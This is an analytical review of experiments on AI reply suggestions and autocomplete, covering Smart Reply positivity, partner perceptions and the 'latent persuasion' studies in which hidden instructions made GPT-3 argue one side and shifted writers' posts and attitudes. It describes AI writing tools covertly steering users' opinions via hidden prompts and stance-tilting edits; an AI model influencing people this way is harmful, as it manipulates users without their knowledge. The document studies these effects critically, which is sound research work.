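Kannan and colleagues knew about the positive lean and thought it reflected how people write email. Positive replies may be more common, and people who have to refuse may prefer something less direct than "I can't make it". They may then word refusals in too many different ways for any one of them to rank high. Complaints may vary in the same way, which could explain the restaurant keyboard's lean.

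Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024), in *EnronSR*, found a way to test the defence on real emails. They used a large archive of messages that employees of the energy company Enron sent between 1998 and 2002, which became public after a court case. In May 2022 they created Gmail accounts for 150 of the employees, resent a sample of the old messages to those accounts and recorded the replies Gmail suggested. For 3,406 emails, they had both Gmail's suggestions and the reply a person had actually written.

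A sentiment classifier labelled 81.2% of the suggestions positive. It labelled the human replies negative about twice as often as the suggestions. Two scorers based on word lists gave similar results. In one case an employee had written, "I do not want my name in the article." Gmail's three suggestions were "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me."

Gmail's menus were more positive than the Enron staff's replies, despite Google's rule about negative options. The comparison may have favoured Gmail, because it suggested no replies to 64% of the emails that staff had answered, and those may have been harder to answer. But people shown two acceptances and a refusal can still refuse. The Enron staff also wrote their replies two decades before the test. Shay and colleagues judged that no more than 7% of a sample of replies contained outdated language, though office manners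 could have changed in ways this check would miss.

Some evidence also supports the developers. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, collected twelve emails that a German sales director had received and asked five employees of another company to write three short, typical answers to each. Among the employees' most common answers, 78% were positive, compared with 86% of Google's suggestions for the same emails. Each set had 36 replies, so the difference is about three replies. People at work seem to write positive short replies most of the time, and Google's suggestions are even more positive, though how much more depends on whose emails they are compared with.

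Users may like the exaggeration. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can't Reply with That*, studied which suggestions people clicked in Microsoft's Outlook and found that they preferred short, positive and polite ones. They also interviewed fifteen employees of a large technology company about reply suggestions. Only one had noticed that the suggestions were mostly positive, and this person didn't mind.

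Robertson and colleagues got a different result when they asked people to correct replies instead of choosing them. They showed 259 online workers short emails with suggested replies and asked them to improve the replies. Most of the replies came from a commercial email service, some lightly edited, and the researchers had deliberately picked ones likely to cause problems. For example, the reply to someone promising to send attachments later was "You are fantastic!" The workers generally made such replies less positive. One explained that "amazing seems a little over the top". People who can edit a suggestion may therefore undo some of its slant, which they can't do if tapping it sends it immediately.

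Robertson and colleagues also give an example in which an overly positive reply would be harmful. Someone asks, "Are you feeling better today?" and the software suggests "Yes, doing great!" A person who is still ill might tap it to avoid a longer conversation, and a friend who might have helped would not know that they needed it.

### Giving the buttons to one person at a time

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) built a chat program and used it to run two experiments on how smart replies affect conversations, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. Tapping a smart reply in the program sends it.

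In the first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, chatted online. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the marketplace to deal with unfairly rejected work, a subject most of them had reason to care about. The program decided at random, separately for each person, whether to show smart replies from Google's model, so in some pairs both people had them, in some only one did, and in others neither did. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies or which of their partner's messages were smart replies. The chats lasted about seven minutes and had 21 messages on average.

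Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages, close to the 12% that Google had reported for phone replies in Inbox. (Hohenstein and colleagues misquote Google's figure as a share of all Gmail messages.) People who had the smart reply buttons sent about 10% more messages per minute.

Hohenstein and colleagues wanted to know how receiving smart replies affects someone. Because the smart reply buttons were assigned at random, the researchers could fairly compare people whose partners had them with people whose partners did not. Comparing people by how often their partners tapped the buttons would be misleading, because frequent tappers may be friendlier, busier or less interested to begin with.

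That comparison gives the effect of a partner having smart replies. To get the effect of a partner using them, the researchers scaled it up, because having the buttons changed only a small share of what people sent:

effect of use = difference in the outcome ÷ difference in the partner's use

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people whose partners had smart-reply buttons scored 0.03 higher on sentiment, and that the buttons raised the share of the partners' messages that were smart replies from 0 to 0.15. The estimated effect of use is then 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.2, which economists call an instrumental-variable estimate. This is the effect of a partner switching from no smart replies to only smart replies, a much bigger change than most people in the experiment experienced.

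The more smart replies a partner sent, the more positive a person's own typed messages became (b = 0.208, p = .031). Hohenstein and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, on a scale from −1 to 1, and excluded any smart replies the person had sent. When 14.3% of a partner's messages were smart replies, the estimated increase was small, about 0.03 points. A likely reason is that people in conversation tend to adopt each other's wording, though the experiment did not test this.

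The estimate depends on the assumption that a partner's buttons could affect a person only through the smart replies the partner sent. If seeing cheerful suggestions made the partner type more cheerfully, some of the effect would come from the partner's own words. Messages from people who had the buttons were significantly more positive when smart replies were counted (b = 0.026, p = .042), but not when they were left out (b = 0.019, p = .18). Hohenstein and colleagues conclude that seeing the suggestions did not change what people typed. But 0.019 is nearly three quarters of 0.026, so the result is also compatible with a modest effect on typing that the experiment was too small to detect.

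### How people judged their partners

After the chat, participants rated how cooperative their partner had been and described the partner's personality using a list of adjectives. The researchers used these descriptions to compute scores for dominance and affiliation (warmth towards others). A partner's use of smart replies raised ratings of cooperation (p = .018) and affiliation (p = .007) but had no detectable effect on dominance.

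After reading an explanation of smart replies, participants also guessed how often their partner had used them. Their guesses were only weakly correlated with their partner's actual use (0.22). Participants who thought their partner had used more smart replies found them less cooperative, less warm and more dominant, even when the researchers took actual use into account.

These results are compatible, because most people couldn't tell which messages were smart replies. Someone who taps "Sounds good!" comes across as agreeable as long as the other person believes they typed it. But the evidence for the penalty is weaker than the evidence for the benefit, because only access to smart replies was randomly assigned. A curt or off-topic partner could have caused both the low rating and the suspicion of automation.

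The benefit was measured by a stranger's rating after seven minutes. Hohenstein and colleagues leave it to longer studies to test whether it would last in a friendship, where one person might eventually notice how often the other writes "Sounds good!"

### Replies made positive or negative on purpose

The second experiment put 291 new pairs into four groups. Both members of a pair saw Google's smart replies, only positive replies, only negative replies, or no suggested replies. The positive replies included "I like it" and "I can't agree more", and the negative ones included "I don't get it" and "No you are not". The program drew the positive and negative replies at random from lists that online workers had rated earlier, so they did not adapt to the conversation as Google's did.

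| Comparison of sentiment | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Negative replies against positive replies | d = 0.35, negative lower | .007 |
| Negative replies against Google's replies | d = 0.32, negative lower | .018 |
| Google's replies against positive replies | not significant | .61 |
| Google's replies against no replies | not significant | .58 |
| All four groups, typed messages only | not significant | .78 |

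Google's standard smart replies had about the same effect as replies the researchers had chosen for being positive. But chats with Google's replies were not detectably more positive than chats with no smart replies. The experiment clearly shows that the slant of suggested replies affects the sentiment of chats, but gives little evidence that Google's replies make people write more positively than they would unaided.

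When Hohenstein and colleagues removed the smart replies from the transcripts and scored only what people had typed, the four groups were nearly the same, so most of the measured shift came from the smart replies themselves. In a hypothetical chat of 20 messages, two people type 17, with an average score of 0.10, and send three smart replies. If the smart replies score 0.50 each, the whole chat averages 0.16. If they score −0.30 each, it averages 0.04. The first chat scores four times as high as the second, even though the typed messages are equally positive in both.

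Scoring the whole transcript is the right way to measure what the messages say, since the senders chose to send the smart replies. The typed messages are better evidence of whether people became more cheerful or more hostile, and they show almost no change.

Removing smart replies from the analysis could hide a real rise in positive typing. If people use the buttons for friendly acknowledgements that they would otherwise have typed, the remaining typed messages will contain more of the argument and less of the courtesy. Some people also type out a suggestion instead of tapping it. One employee interviewed by Robertson and colleagues had done this to keep "a little bit of autonomy", and several of Wenker's participants copied suggested wording into the box for their own answers. An analysis that removes only tapped replies would count those words as the writer's own.

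The two experiments also seem inconsistent on one point. If receiving positive smart replies makes people type more positively, as the first experiment indicates, typed messages in the second should have been more positive in the group with positive replies than in the group with negative ones. They hardly differed. An effect of about 0.03 points may have been too small to detect. Random replies may also have been too clumsy to influence the tone of a conversation, since "I can't agree more" makes little sense after a question. Or the first result may have been partly luck, since its p-value was .031 and the study tested many outcomes. The effect on a partner's typing therefore needs another experiment before anyone relies on it.

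Participants' expectations may also have affected the chats. In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone with smart replies that artificial intelligence would suggest messages, and told the others that they were using a standard messaging system. People in the first experiment judged partners more negatively when they suspected them of using smart replies, so knowing about the AI could by itself have made the chats cooler and offset some of the positive wording.

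Hohenstein and colleagues also counted emotional words with LIWC. Chats with positive or Google replies contained more of them than chats with no smart replies (d = 0.27), and chats with negative replies contained fewer (d = 0.45). The count includes both positive and negative emotion words, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean happier language. It was probably lower in chats with negative replies because replies such as "No you are not" express disagreement without naming an emotion.

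### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

A version of the same paper posted two years before publication, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021), made the broader claim that positive replies and Google's replies both made conversations more positive than negative replies or no replies did. It supported this with a single test result (p = .007, d = 0.352). In the published paper, the same numbers apply only to the difference between positive and negative replies, and a separate test found no significant difference between Google's replies and none.

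The preprint's results also do not separate tapped messages from typed ones. A reader of the preprint could easily conclude that Google's buttons make people write more positively, but the published analysis does not establish this.

According to the published summary, smart replies increase the use of positive emotional language. The evidence for this comes from the first experiment, where having Google's replies raised the sentiment of the messages people sent by 0.026 points. A similar comparison in the second experiment showed no significant rise. Together, the results suggest that an ordinary set of smart replies adds little, if anything, to the sentiment of a chat.

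### A matching task and an office inbox

Hannah Mieczkowski, a Stanford communication researcher who also worked on the chat experiments, studied smart replies in a task with less room for opinion. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email*, she recruited 35 pairs of strangers. In each pair, one person, the director, had to explain to the other how to put ten complicated shapes in order. In half the pairs, the director had to use Google's smart replies.

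The suggestions were overwhelmingly positive, even though the task of describing shapes gave little reason for enthusiasm. In a preliminary analysis, directors with smart replies also used more positive language than directors without them. The published version, by Mieczkowski, Hancock and colleagues (2021), makes a more cautious claim, quoted by Wenker, that messages combining human and AI text contained "marginally more positive emotion words" than messages in the control group.

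Unlike the restaurant study, this experiment has a comparison group, but with fewer than twenty pairs in each group it could detect only a large effect. Directors had no choice about using smart replies, so the experiment can't show how much people would use them on their own. The finding also covers tapped and typed words together, so it doesn't show that directors typed anything differently.

Wenker's experiment was larger and closer to ordinary work. In July 2022, 346 employees of two German companies answered the twelve sales emails described above. One group could choose from the three answers colleagues had written, and another from Google's three suggestions. A third group also had Google's suggestions, but only a few seconds for each email. Everyone could type their own answer instead.

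| | Colleagues' replies | Google's replies | Google's replies, little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment offered | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average sentiment of answers | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 92.1% | 87.4% | 83.0% |

More positive suggestions led to more positive answers, and all the differences between the groups' answers were statistically significant. The gap between the answers (0.11) was smaller than the gap between the suggestions (0.19) because people with the less positive menu either chose its more positive options or typed something warmer. The instructions, which were to give a neutral or moderately agreeable answer when unsure, may have encouraged this.

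Wenker attributes the effect to priming, in which a word or phrase influences what a person does next without their noticing, and describes the result as a loss of human agency. A simpler explanation fits just as well. Nearly nine in ten answers in the group with Google's suggestions were accepted suggestions, so more positive suggestions would produce more positive answers even if nobody's thinking had changed. Wenker scored chosen and typed answers together, so the two explanations can't be separated. Wenker also left out a group without suggestions, because the design needed a measure of the sentiment of the suggestions in every group.

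Time pressure unexpectedly led people to accept fewer suggestions, especially when the suggestions fitted badly. When one email asked two questions, 46% of the hurried group typed a reply instead of using the buttons. Another email asked the recipient to confirm an arrival time, which a stock phrase can't do. In interviews, employees said they would not send an incorrect answer just to save time. The hurried group's replies were still more positive than those of colleagues who had the same suggestions but no time limit. It is hard to say why without separate scores for typed text.

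Google's smart replies raised the sentiment of answers in the German offices, where they were compared with colleagues' less positive suggestions and people accepted most of the suggestions they saw. They made no detectable difference to sentiment in the second chat experiment, where they were compared with no suggestions. If smart replies made up about the same share of those chats as of the earlier ones, people typed around six out of seven messages themselves.

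### Replies from newer language models

All of these experiments used stock replies. A language model can instead write a new reply for each email, but then there is no fixed list in which people have checked every sentence. Shay and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They gave it Enron emails, told it only to write a response, and collected 3,683 replies.

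GPT-3's replies were significantly less skewed towards the positive than Gmail's suggestions, and closer to the mix of sentiment in what people had written. Their first sentences averaged 9.5 words, compared with 9.8 for people and about 3 for Gmail's suggestions. This suggests that a reply generator need not be as positive as Smart Reply. Smart Reply's positivity may come partly from offering only very short, very common sentences.

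A system can produce the right mix of replies overall and still suggest the wrong one to a particular person. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-3's replies averaged 0.31 against what the employee had written. Gmail's averaged 0.25, even though the researchers counted only the closest of its three suggestions. These low scores are unsurprising, since neither system was told what the employee wanted to say. An email about a forthcoming article, for example, doesn't show that its recipient would rather not be named.

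*Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a phone email tool that suggests sentences after the user taps a sentence in the email they are reading and types a short answer or an instruction. The tool can also turn these pieces into a complete email and highlight the changes. This gives the user more control over the content than three ready-made buttons do. It also makes it much harder to separate typed text from inserted text, because someone may type "no, busy Friday" and send a courteous paragraph that states their refusal in the software's words.

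## Social media posts written with an assistant that takes a side

Phrase keyboards and reply buttons mostly changed how positive a text sounded. An assistant that completes whole sentences can also supply arguments, so its slant may affect which side of a public question the text takes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this on 1,506 people in the United States, then asked them for their own opinion (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Writers in the restaurant study also gave their own ratings afterwards, but 38 people were too few to detect a small change.

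Jakesch and colleagues were looking for an influence they call latent persuasion. A language model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier to write down, and its users may come to express them and even hold them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which someone composes a message to convince an audience, latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it. A model's preference can come from its training text and may vary between products and users, which makes it harder to spot than an advertisement.

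### The writing task

Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion page with the question "Is social media good for society?" and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers chose the question because most people can say something about it and few have entrenched views. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 to write with one that argued it is bad. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes of work.

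The assistant was a form of autocomplete. About a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, it began suggesting a continuation in grey text, which appeared letter by letter at an uneven speed that imitated a human co-writer. It kept going until it had suggested at least two sentences. The writer could accept the suggestion one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one, or resume typing.

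### Giving a language model an opinion

GPT-3, the model behind the assistant, continues whatever text it receives. Jakesch and colleagues therefore steered its suggestions toward one opinion by changing the text rather than the model. Before the participant's words, the software inserted the instruction "Explain why social media is good for society:", or the same sentence with "bad" in place of "good". Participants never saw the instruction.

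This worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side. After three sentences attacking social media, the most likely continuation is a fourth attack, so the model tended to continue the writer's argument. The researchers steered the suggestions back to the assigned side by adding a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good" (or "bad"). They also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples), but the fine-tuned models' suggestions did not consistently support the intended side.

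Human judges then labelled a sample of the suggestions. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model finished a sentence the writer had begun, 62% took the intended side and 19% were balanced. That drop makes sense, because it is hard to finish a sentence that opens with "The trouble with social media is" by praising social media.

The film-review researchers had trained a separate model for each slant. Adding two lines of hidden text takes much less work, and any company that runs a writing tool on a language model could do it.

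### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When several judges labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

| | Critical assistant | No assistant | Favourable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Sentences arguing that it is bad | 53% | 36% | 25% |
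| Writers who later said it is good for society | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| Writers who later said it is not | 41% | 33% | 25% |

(For critical sentences written without an assistant, the paper's text gives 38% and its chart 36%. The chart's figure fits the other results better.)

Jakesch and colleagues report that sentences were 2.04 times more likely to praise social media with the favourable assistant, and 2.0 times more likely to criticise it with the critical one. These figures come from logistic regression and match ratios of odds, not of shares. The share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to 45%, a factor of only 1.6, while the odds about doubled, from 0.39 (28 to 72) to 0.82 (45 to 55). The share of critical sentences rose by a factor of 1.5. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Cornell University's news story on the experiment, overstates the result by describing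 people as twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. The judges also labelled sentences, not paragraphs.

The researchers also gave each post an average score, counting a favourable sentence as 1, a critical one as −1 and any other as 0. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 points towards its own side (d = 0.5). Jakesch and colleagues call this effect large, although by the usual convention it is medium. Their confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.33, looks too narrow. With about 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.58, it should run from roughly 0.22 to 0.36, so the researchers probably treated sentences by the same person as independent. Even with the wider interval, the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

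People who wrote alone tended to open with two favourable sentences, follow them with two critical ones and end with a critical conclusion. The assistants made posts more favourable or more critical from the first sentence, but the posts still became more critical towards the end.

### Whether people were just saving time

Paid participants have a reason to accept whatever finishes the task. To test whether haste explained the shift, the researchers compared fast and slow writers. The shift was 0.38 points among people who took less than 160 seconds and still 0.20 points (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, so haste seems to explain only part of the effect.

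Accepting long suggestions helps people finish early, so grouping people by speed also partly groups them by how much they accepted. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of carelessness.

*Reactive Writers*, a later analysis by Bhat and colleagues of logs from 1,291 of the experiment's sessions, gives another reason to doubt that people were mainly saving time. People spent 269 seconds on their posts without an assistant and about 250 with one, a small saving because they had to read suggestions before accepting them. However, the researchers had excluded 9% of the people who wrote alone and 17% of those with an assistant because their logs were incomplete or their sessions were unusual, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

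### How much of the text came from the assistant

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. They wrote another 25% jointly with the assistant, usually by starting a sentence and letting the assistant finish it, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant. The median writer in the log analysis accepted 28 of 112 words.

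Jakesch and colleagues point to the 63% as evidence that people did not accept suggestions blindly. But the accepted text could still account for most of the shift in the posts, as a rough calculation for the favourable assistant shows:

1. Without an assistant, the average sentence scored −0.08 (28% favourable minus 36% critical).
2. If 86% of the sentences accepted whole were favourable and the rest neutral, they averaged 0.86. That is 0.94 points higher, on 11.5% of sentences, and adds 0.11 to the overall average.
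3. If 62% of the jointly written sentences were favourable and the rest neutral, they averaged 0.62. That is 0.70 points higher, on 25% of sentences, and adds 0.18.
4. Before rounding, the two come to 0.28, which is also the difference between the two groups in the table.

This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because some of the remaining suggestions were probably critical, and people who accepted praise of social media may have been planning to praise it anyway. But by this calculation, the posts could have shifted this much even if the sentences people wrote unaided had not changed. In the chat experiments, most of the shift disappeared once the researchers removed the tapped replies. Jakesch and colleagues report no separate score for unaided sentences.

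In the log analysis, the suggestions appeared to have some influence beyond the words people accepted. The favourable assistant often suggested text about global connections and access to information, and the critical one about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw more suggestions on a topic wrote more about it, even after accounting for accepted text.

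Either way, the opinion expressed in the posts changed.

### What people said they thought

After writing, participants answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" with yes, no or a neutral answer. The researchers placed other material between the writing and this question to make the connection less obvious. Of those who used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

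The share saying yes rose from 35% to 45%, so the assistant must have changed the answers of at least one person in ten. The number could be higher if some people moved the opposite way.

Measured by effect size, reported attitudes changed less than half as much as the text. Part of that gap arises because a single three-way answer varies more from person to person than an average over about six sentences, which makes the effect size smaller. If yes counts as 1, neutral as 0 and no as −1, the survey average moved by about 0.18 points with the favourable assistant, more than half the 0.29-point change in the posts.

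One would expect attitudes to shift less than the posts did, because people could add a suggestion to a post with a few keystrokes, but the survey offered no suggestions. The survey result is therefore better evidence than the posts are that the assistants affected what people thought, at least for a few minutes.

No group wrote with a balanced assistant, so having any assistant at all could in principle explain part of the difference from the people who wrote alone. This is unlikely to matter much, because the two assistants worked in the same way and moved both measures by similar amounts in opposite directions. A general effect of assistance would have shifted both assisted groups in the same direction.

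### Whether writers noticed

Most participants did not describe the assistant as biased. Among people whose view it supported, 80% agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and 10% disagreed. Even among those whose view it opposed, 52% agreed and 30% disagreed. Two thirds of this group also called it knowledgeable.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34% agreed when the assistant had supported their view, compared with about 20% when it had opposed their view. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of both the assistant's slant and its influence.

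The evidence on the slant is fairly strong, though the question's wording makes it less clear. A person can find a one-sided list of arguments reasonable, and the question gave them no way to call it reasonable but unbalanced.

The evidence that people misjudge the assistant's influence on them is weaker, because many of those who denied being influenced may have been right. A quarter accepted no suggestions, and the survey result could arise if only about one in ten people changed their answer. Showing that people misjudged the influence would require knowing which individuals changed, but this experiment can only compare groups.

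Bhat and colleagues had 19 other people do the same task, then interviewed them straight afterwards while replaying their writing sessions. Some had noticed the slant. One said of the favourable assistant, "I'm noticing how positive these suggestions seem to be". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but knowingly accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong" and ended up with a different post.

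### Earlier opinions and guesses about the purpose

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because stating a view first might have made them stick to it. The main comparison does not depend on these answers, because participants were randomly assigned.

The assistants also shifted people's recollections of their earlier opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation. This is a problem for any result that divides people by whether the assistant agreed with them. Someone persuaded by the favourable assistant might remember having always liked social media, and the analysis would then count that person as having agreed with it from the start. The findings that people accepted more from an assistant whose slant matched their view, and noticed that slant less, are therefore less certain than the overall shifts.

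Participants may also have tried to give the researchers the answers they seemed to want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, most people mentioned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned an effect on opinions. If those 14% had produced the whole survey shift, each of them would have had to move by about 1.3 points on a scale only 2 points long, which is hard to believe. People can still adjust their answers to suit an experiment without being able to say what it is testing, but the problem looks smaller here than in the restaurant study, where participants were asked about the sentiment of the suggestions after every review.

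A harder problem is that the participants were paid strangers writing for a mock discussion page. *When Stereotypes GTG* warns that paid workers have less reason than ordinary users to check that a suggestion matches what they mean, so experiments may overestimate the influence of long suggestions. In its experiment, 28.5% of the people who received suggestions wrote at least one story in which more than 90% of the words came from those suggestions. People posting under their own names, to readers they know, might be more careful.

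### How strong an ordinary slant is

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, and they expect most commercial assistants to have weaker and less consistent opinions. The second hidden instruction made the assistant especially unlike an ordinary one, which would tend to follow the writer's own argument. The measured effects are therefore a poor guide to what typical autocomplete does today.

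Even without such instructions, language models can change the opinions expressed in text they edit. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve people's posts on disputed topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. A program scored each post's stance before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3 made posts on feminism, abortion and most of the other topics more favourable, and posts on atheism less favourable. Results for the other models were broadly similar.

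These tilts did not always match the opinions in the models' answers to direct questions. The models' answers about atheism were favourable, for example, but the models tended to make posts about it more hostile. A company that tests its model only with direct questions could miss this. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the hidden instructions, the tilt moved in the expected direction. A sufficiently conservative viewpoint reversed the original tilt on abortion, which had been in favour.

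Many writers probably won't correct such tilts. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people in the UK received AI-written paragraphs based on their own ratings, notes or drafts. When asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. Some paragraphs may have needed no correction.

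None of this shows that an ordinary slant changes what anyone thinks. When people only read AI text, the effect can be small. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, readers of standard chatbot summaries averaged 3.57 on an opinion scale, slightly more liberal than the 3.47 of those who read Wikipedia's text. An assistant with a mild slant might have an equally small effect on a single post. Jakesch and colleagues note that their participants used the assistant only once, while people use commercial tools for months or years. The effect could grow with repeated use, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions, and a single session cannot show which would happen.

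### Other topics and firmer beliefs

People's opinions of social media are easy to shift. Many see both good and bad in it, and participants who wrote without the assistant split almost evenly in the survey. Jakesch and colleagues say their findings may not extend to issues on which people hold strong views.

The group has since found similar effects in other experiments. Waldron reports that repeating the experiment on a second topic also swayed participants, and later experiments covered further social issues, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These repetitions are useful, but they come from overlapping teams using similar methods. The US National Science Foundation's record for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* also includes the abstract of a related experiment, in which 200 people introduced themselves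 in writing with an assistant that favoured interests, work or hospitality. The results suggest that the assistant may have changed which of these topics people wrote about.

The independent experiment in *When Stereotypes GTG* found clearer limits. In it, 414 people wrote short stories on a phone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested single words. For a story about a new president, the keyboard sometimes suggested only words for a man and sometimes only words for a woman. Suggesting a woman made stories about female presidents more common than they were without suggestions, but stories about male presidents still outnumbered them. Stories that went against a stereotype did not become the majority in any scenario, even when every suggestion went against it. Writers also rejected suggestions that went against a stereotype much more often than ones that fitted it.

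This is consistent with the social media result, since suggestions shifted what people wrote in both experiments. The keyboard offered one word at a time, which is easy to override, while Jakesch's assistant offered two sentences containing an argument. Stereotypes may also be harder to shift than a lukewarm opinion about social media. Because the experiments differ in both the suggestions and the topic, comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

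### How long a change of view lasts

Participants answered the attitude question minutes after writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift "likely transient, inconsequential" when they considered whether the study had harmed anyone. They later sent participants an explanation of the experiment with a link to a balanced account of the issue. According to Waldron, the team was still studying in 2023 how long such effects last.

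Conversations with chatbots can have longer-lasting effects. For a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), people discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for a position. All the types of argument tested changed attitudes in the short term, and most of the changes remained a week later. But the participants knew they were hearing a case for one side and had to respond to it. A person who accepts half a sentence suggested by an assistant may think about it much less, so the result shows only that a lasting effect is possible.

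### From writers to readers

Jakesch and colleagues argue that the total effect of latent persuasion could be larger than their experiment shows, because other people read the posts that the assistant helped to write. They did not measure whether reading the posts changed anyone's opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this stage with a mathematical model of a social network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts it after reading other people's posts, which an AI system has edited:

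xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and λᵢ is how firmly that person holds to their starting opinion xᵢ(0). Wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, and f is how the AI changes an opinion when it edits a post. In the simplest version, f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν, so each edit moves the post a little towards a fixed position ν. The effect is like adding a person to the network whom everyone knows and whose opinion never changes.

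Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, that they give this starting opinion a weight of 0.2, and that the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The first edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.52. Readers shift slightly towards it, so their next posts start higher, and the AI edits those too. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.56, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit's.

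The amplification depends on people continuing to adjust to one another and taking edited posts as the writers' real views. It would be smaller if readers discounted posts that sound machine-written. The model also leaves out the AI's direct effect on the writer's own opinion, which Jakesch and colleagues measured. If writers also moved towards what the AI wrote for them, opinions would settle closer to the AI's position.

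## Policy essays, biased autocomplete and warnings that did not help

Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic on which few people hold firm views, and asked participants about their earlier views only afterwards. Members of the same team have since run two experiments on policy questions with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

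### Essays on standardized testing

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. It suggested about 24 words at a time, which writers could insert with the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing.

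Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to hide the purpose of the study. Answers ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". People who had written with the biased autocomplete were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone.

A group's average rises by half a point if, for example, half its members move up one step, such as from "not sure" to 4, and the rest don't change their answers. Half a point is about 12% of this scale's range. The favourable assistant in the social media experiment moved the survey average by about 9% of its scale, so the two shifts are similar in size, though the topics and questions differ.

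### What the list of arguments rules out

The autocomplete changed people's attitudes more than reading similar arguments in a list did, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which reproduces the paper's abstract. If the autocomplete had only told people about arguments they hadn't thought of, the list should have changed their attitudes just as much. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete did more than make one side's arguments easier to call to mind.

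But people read the list once, before writing, and could skim it in a few seconds, while autocomplete kept offering arguments throughout the essay. The researchers had also generated the list in advance, so it could not respond to what anyone wrote. If someone paused after "Tests are fair because", the autocomplete would have suggested an ending for that sentence. People may therefore have paid more attention to the autocomplete suggestions and remembered more of them.

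The comparison shows that a quick read of the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Dolan goes further and takes it as a sign that typing alongside the program shapes thought more than reading does. To test that, researchers could show one group the same suggestions at the same moments but disable the tab key.

### Writers who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, but Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci suggested that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned who got autocomplete, but the writers chose whether to accept its suggestions.

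Suppose, with invented numbers, that confident writers make up 30% of every group and average 3.4 on the testing question, perhaps because they have done well on tests. Everyone else averages 2.83, so each group averages 3.0. If the confident writers are the ones who ignore autocomplete, those who accepted no suggestions will average 0.4 points above the control group even if the autocomplete changed nobody's mind.

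Comparing the people who accepted no suggestions with the whole control group could also hide part of a real shift. Opponents of testing had the most reason to reject suggestions that praised it, so they may have made up most of the people who accepted none. A fair comparison would include only the people in the control group who would have rejected every suggestion, but nobody can identify them.

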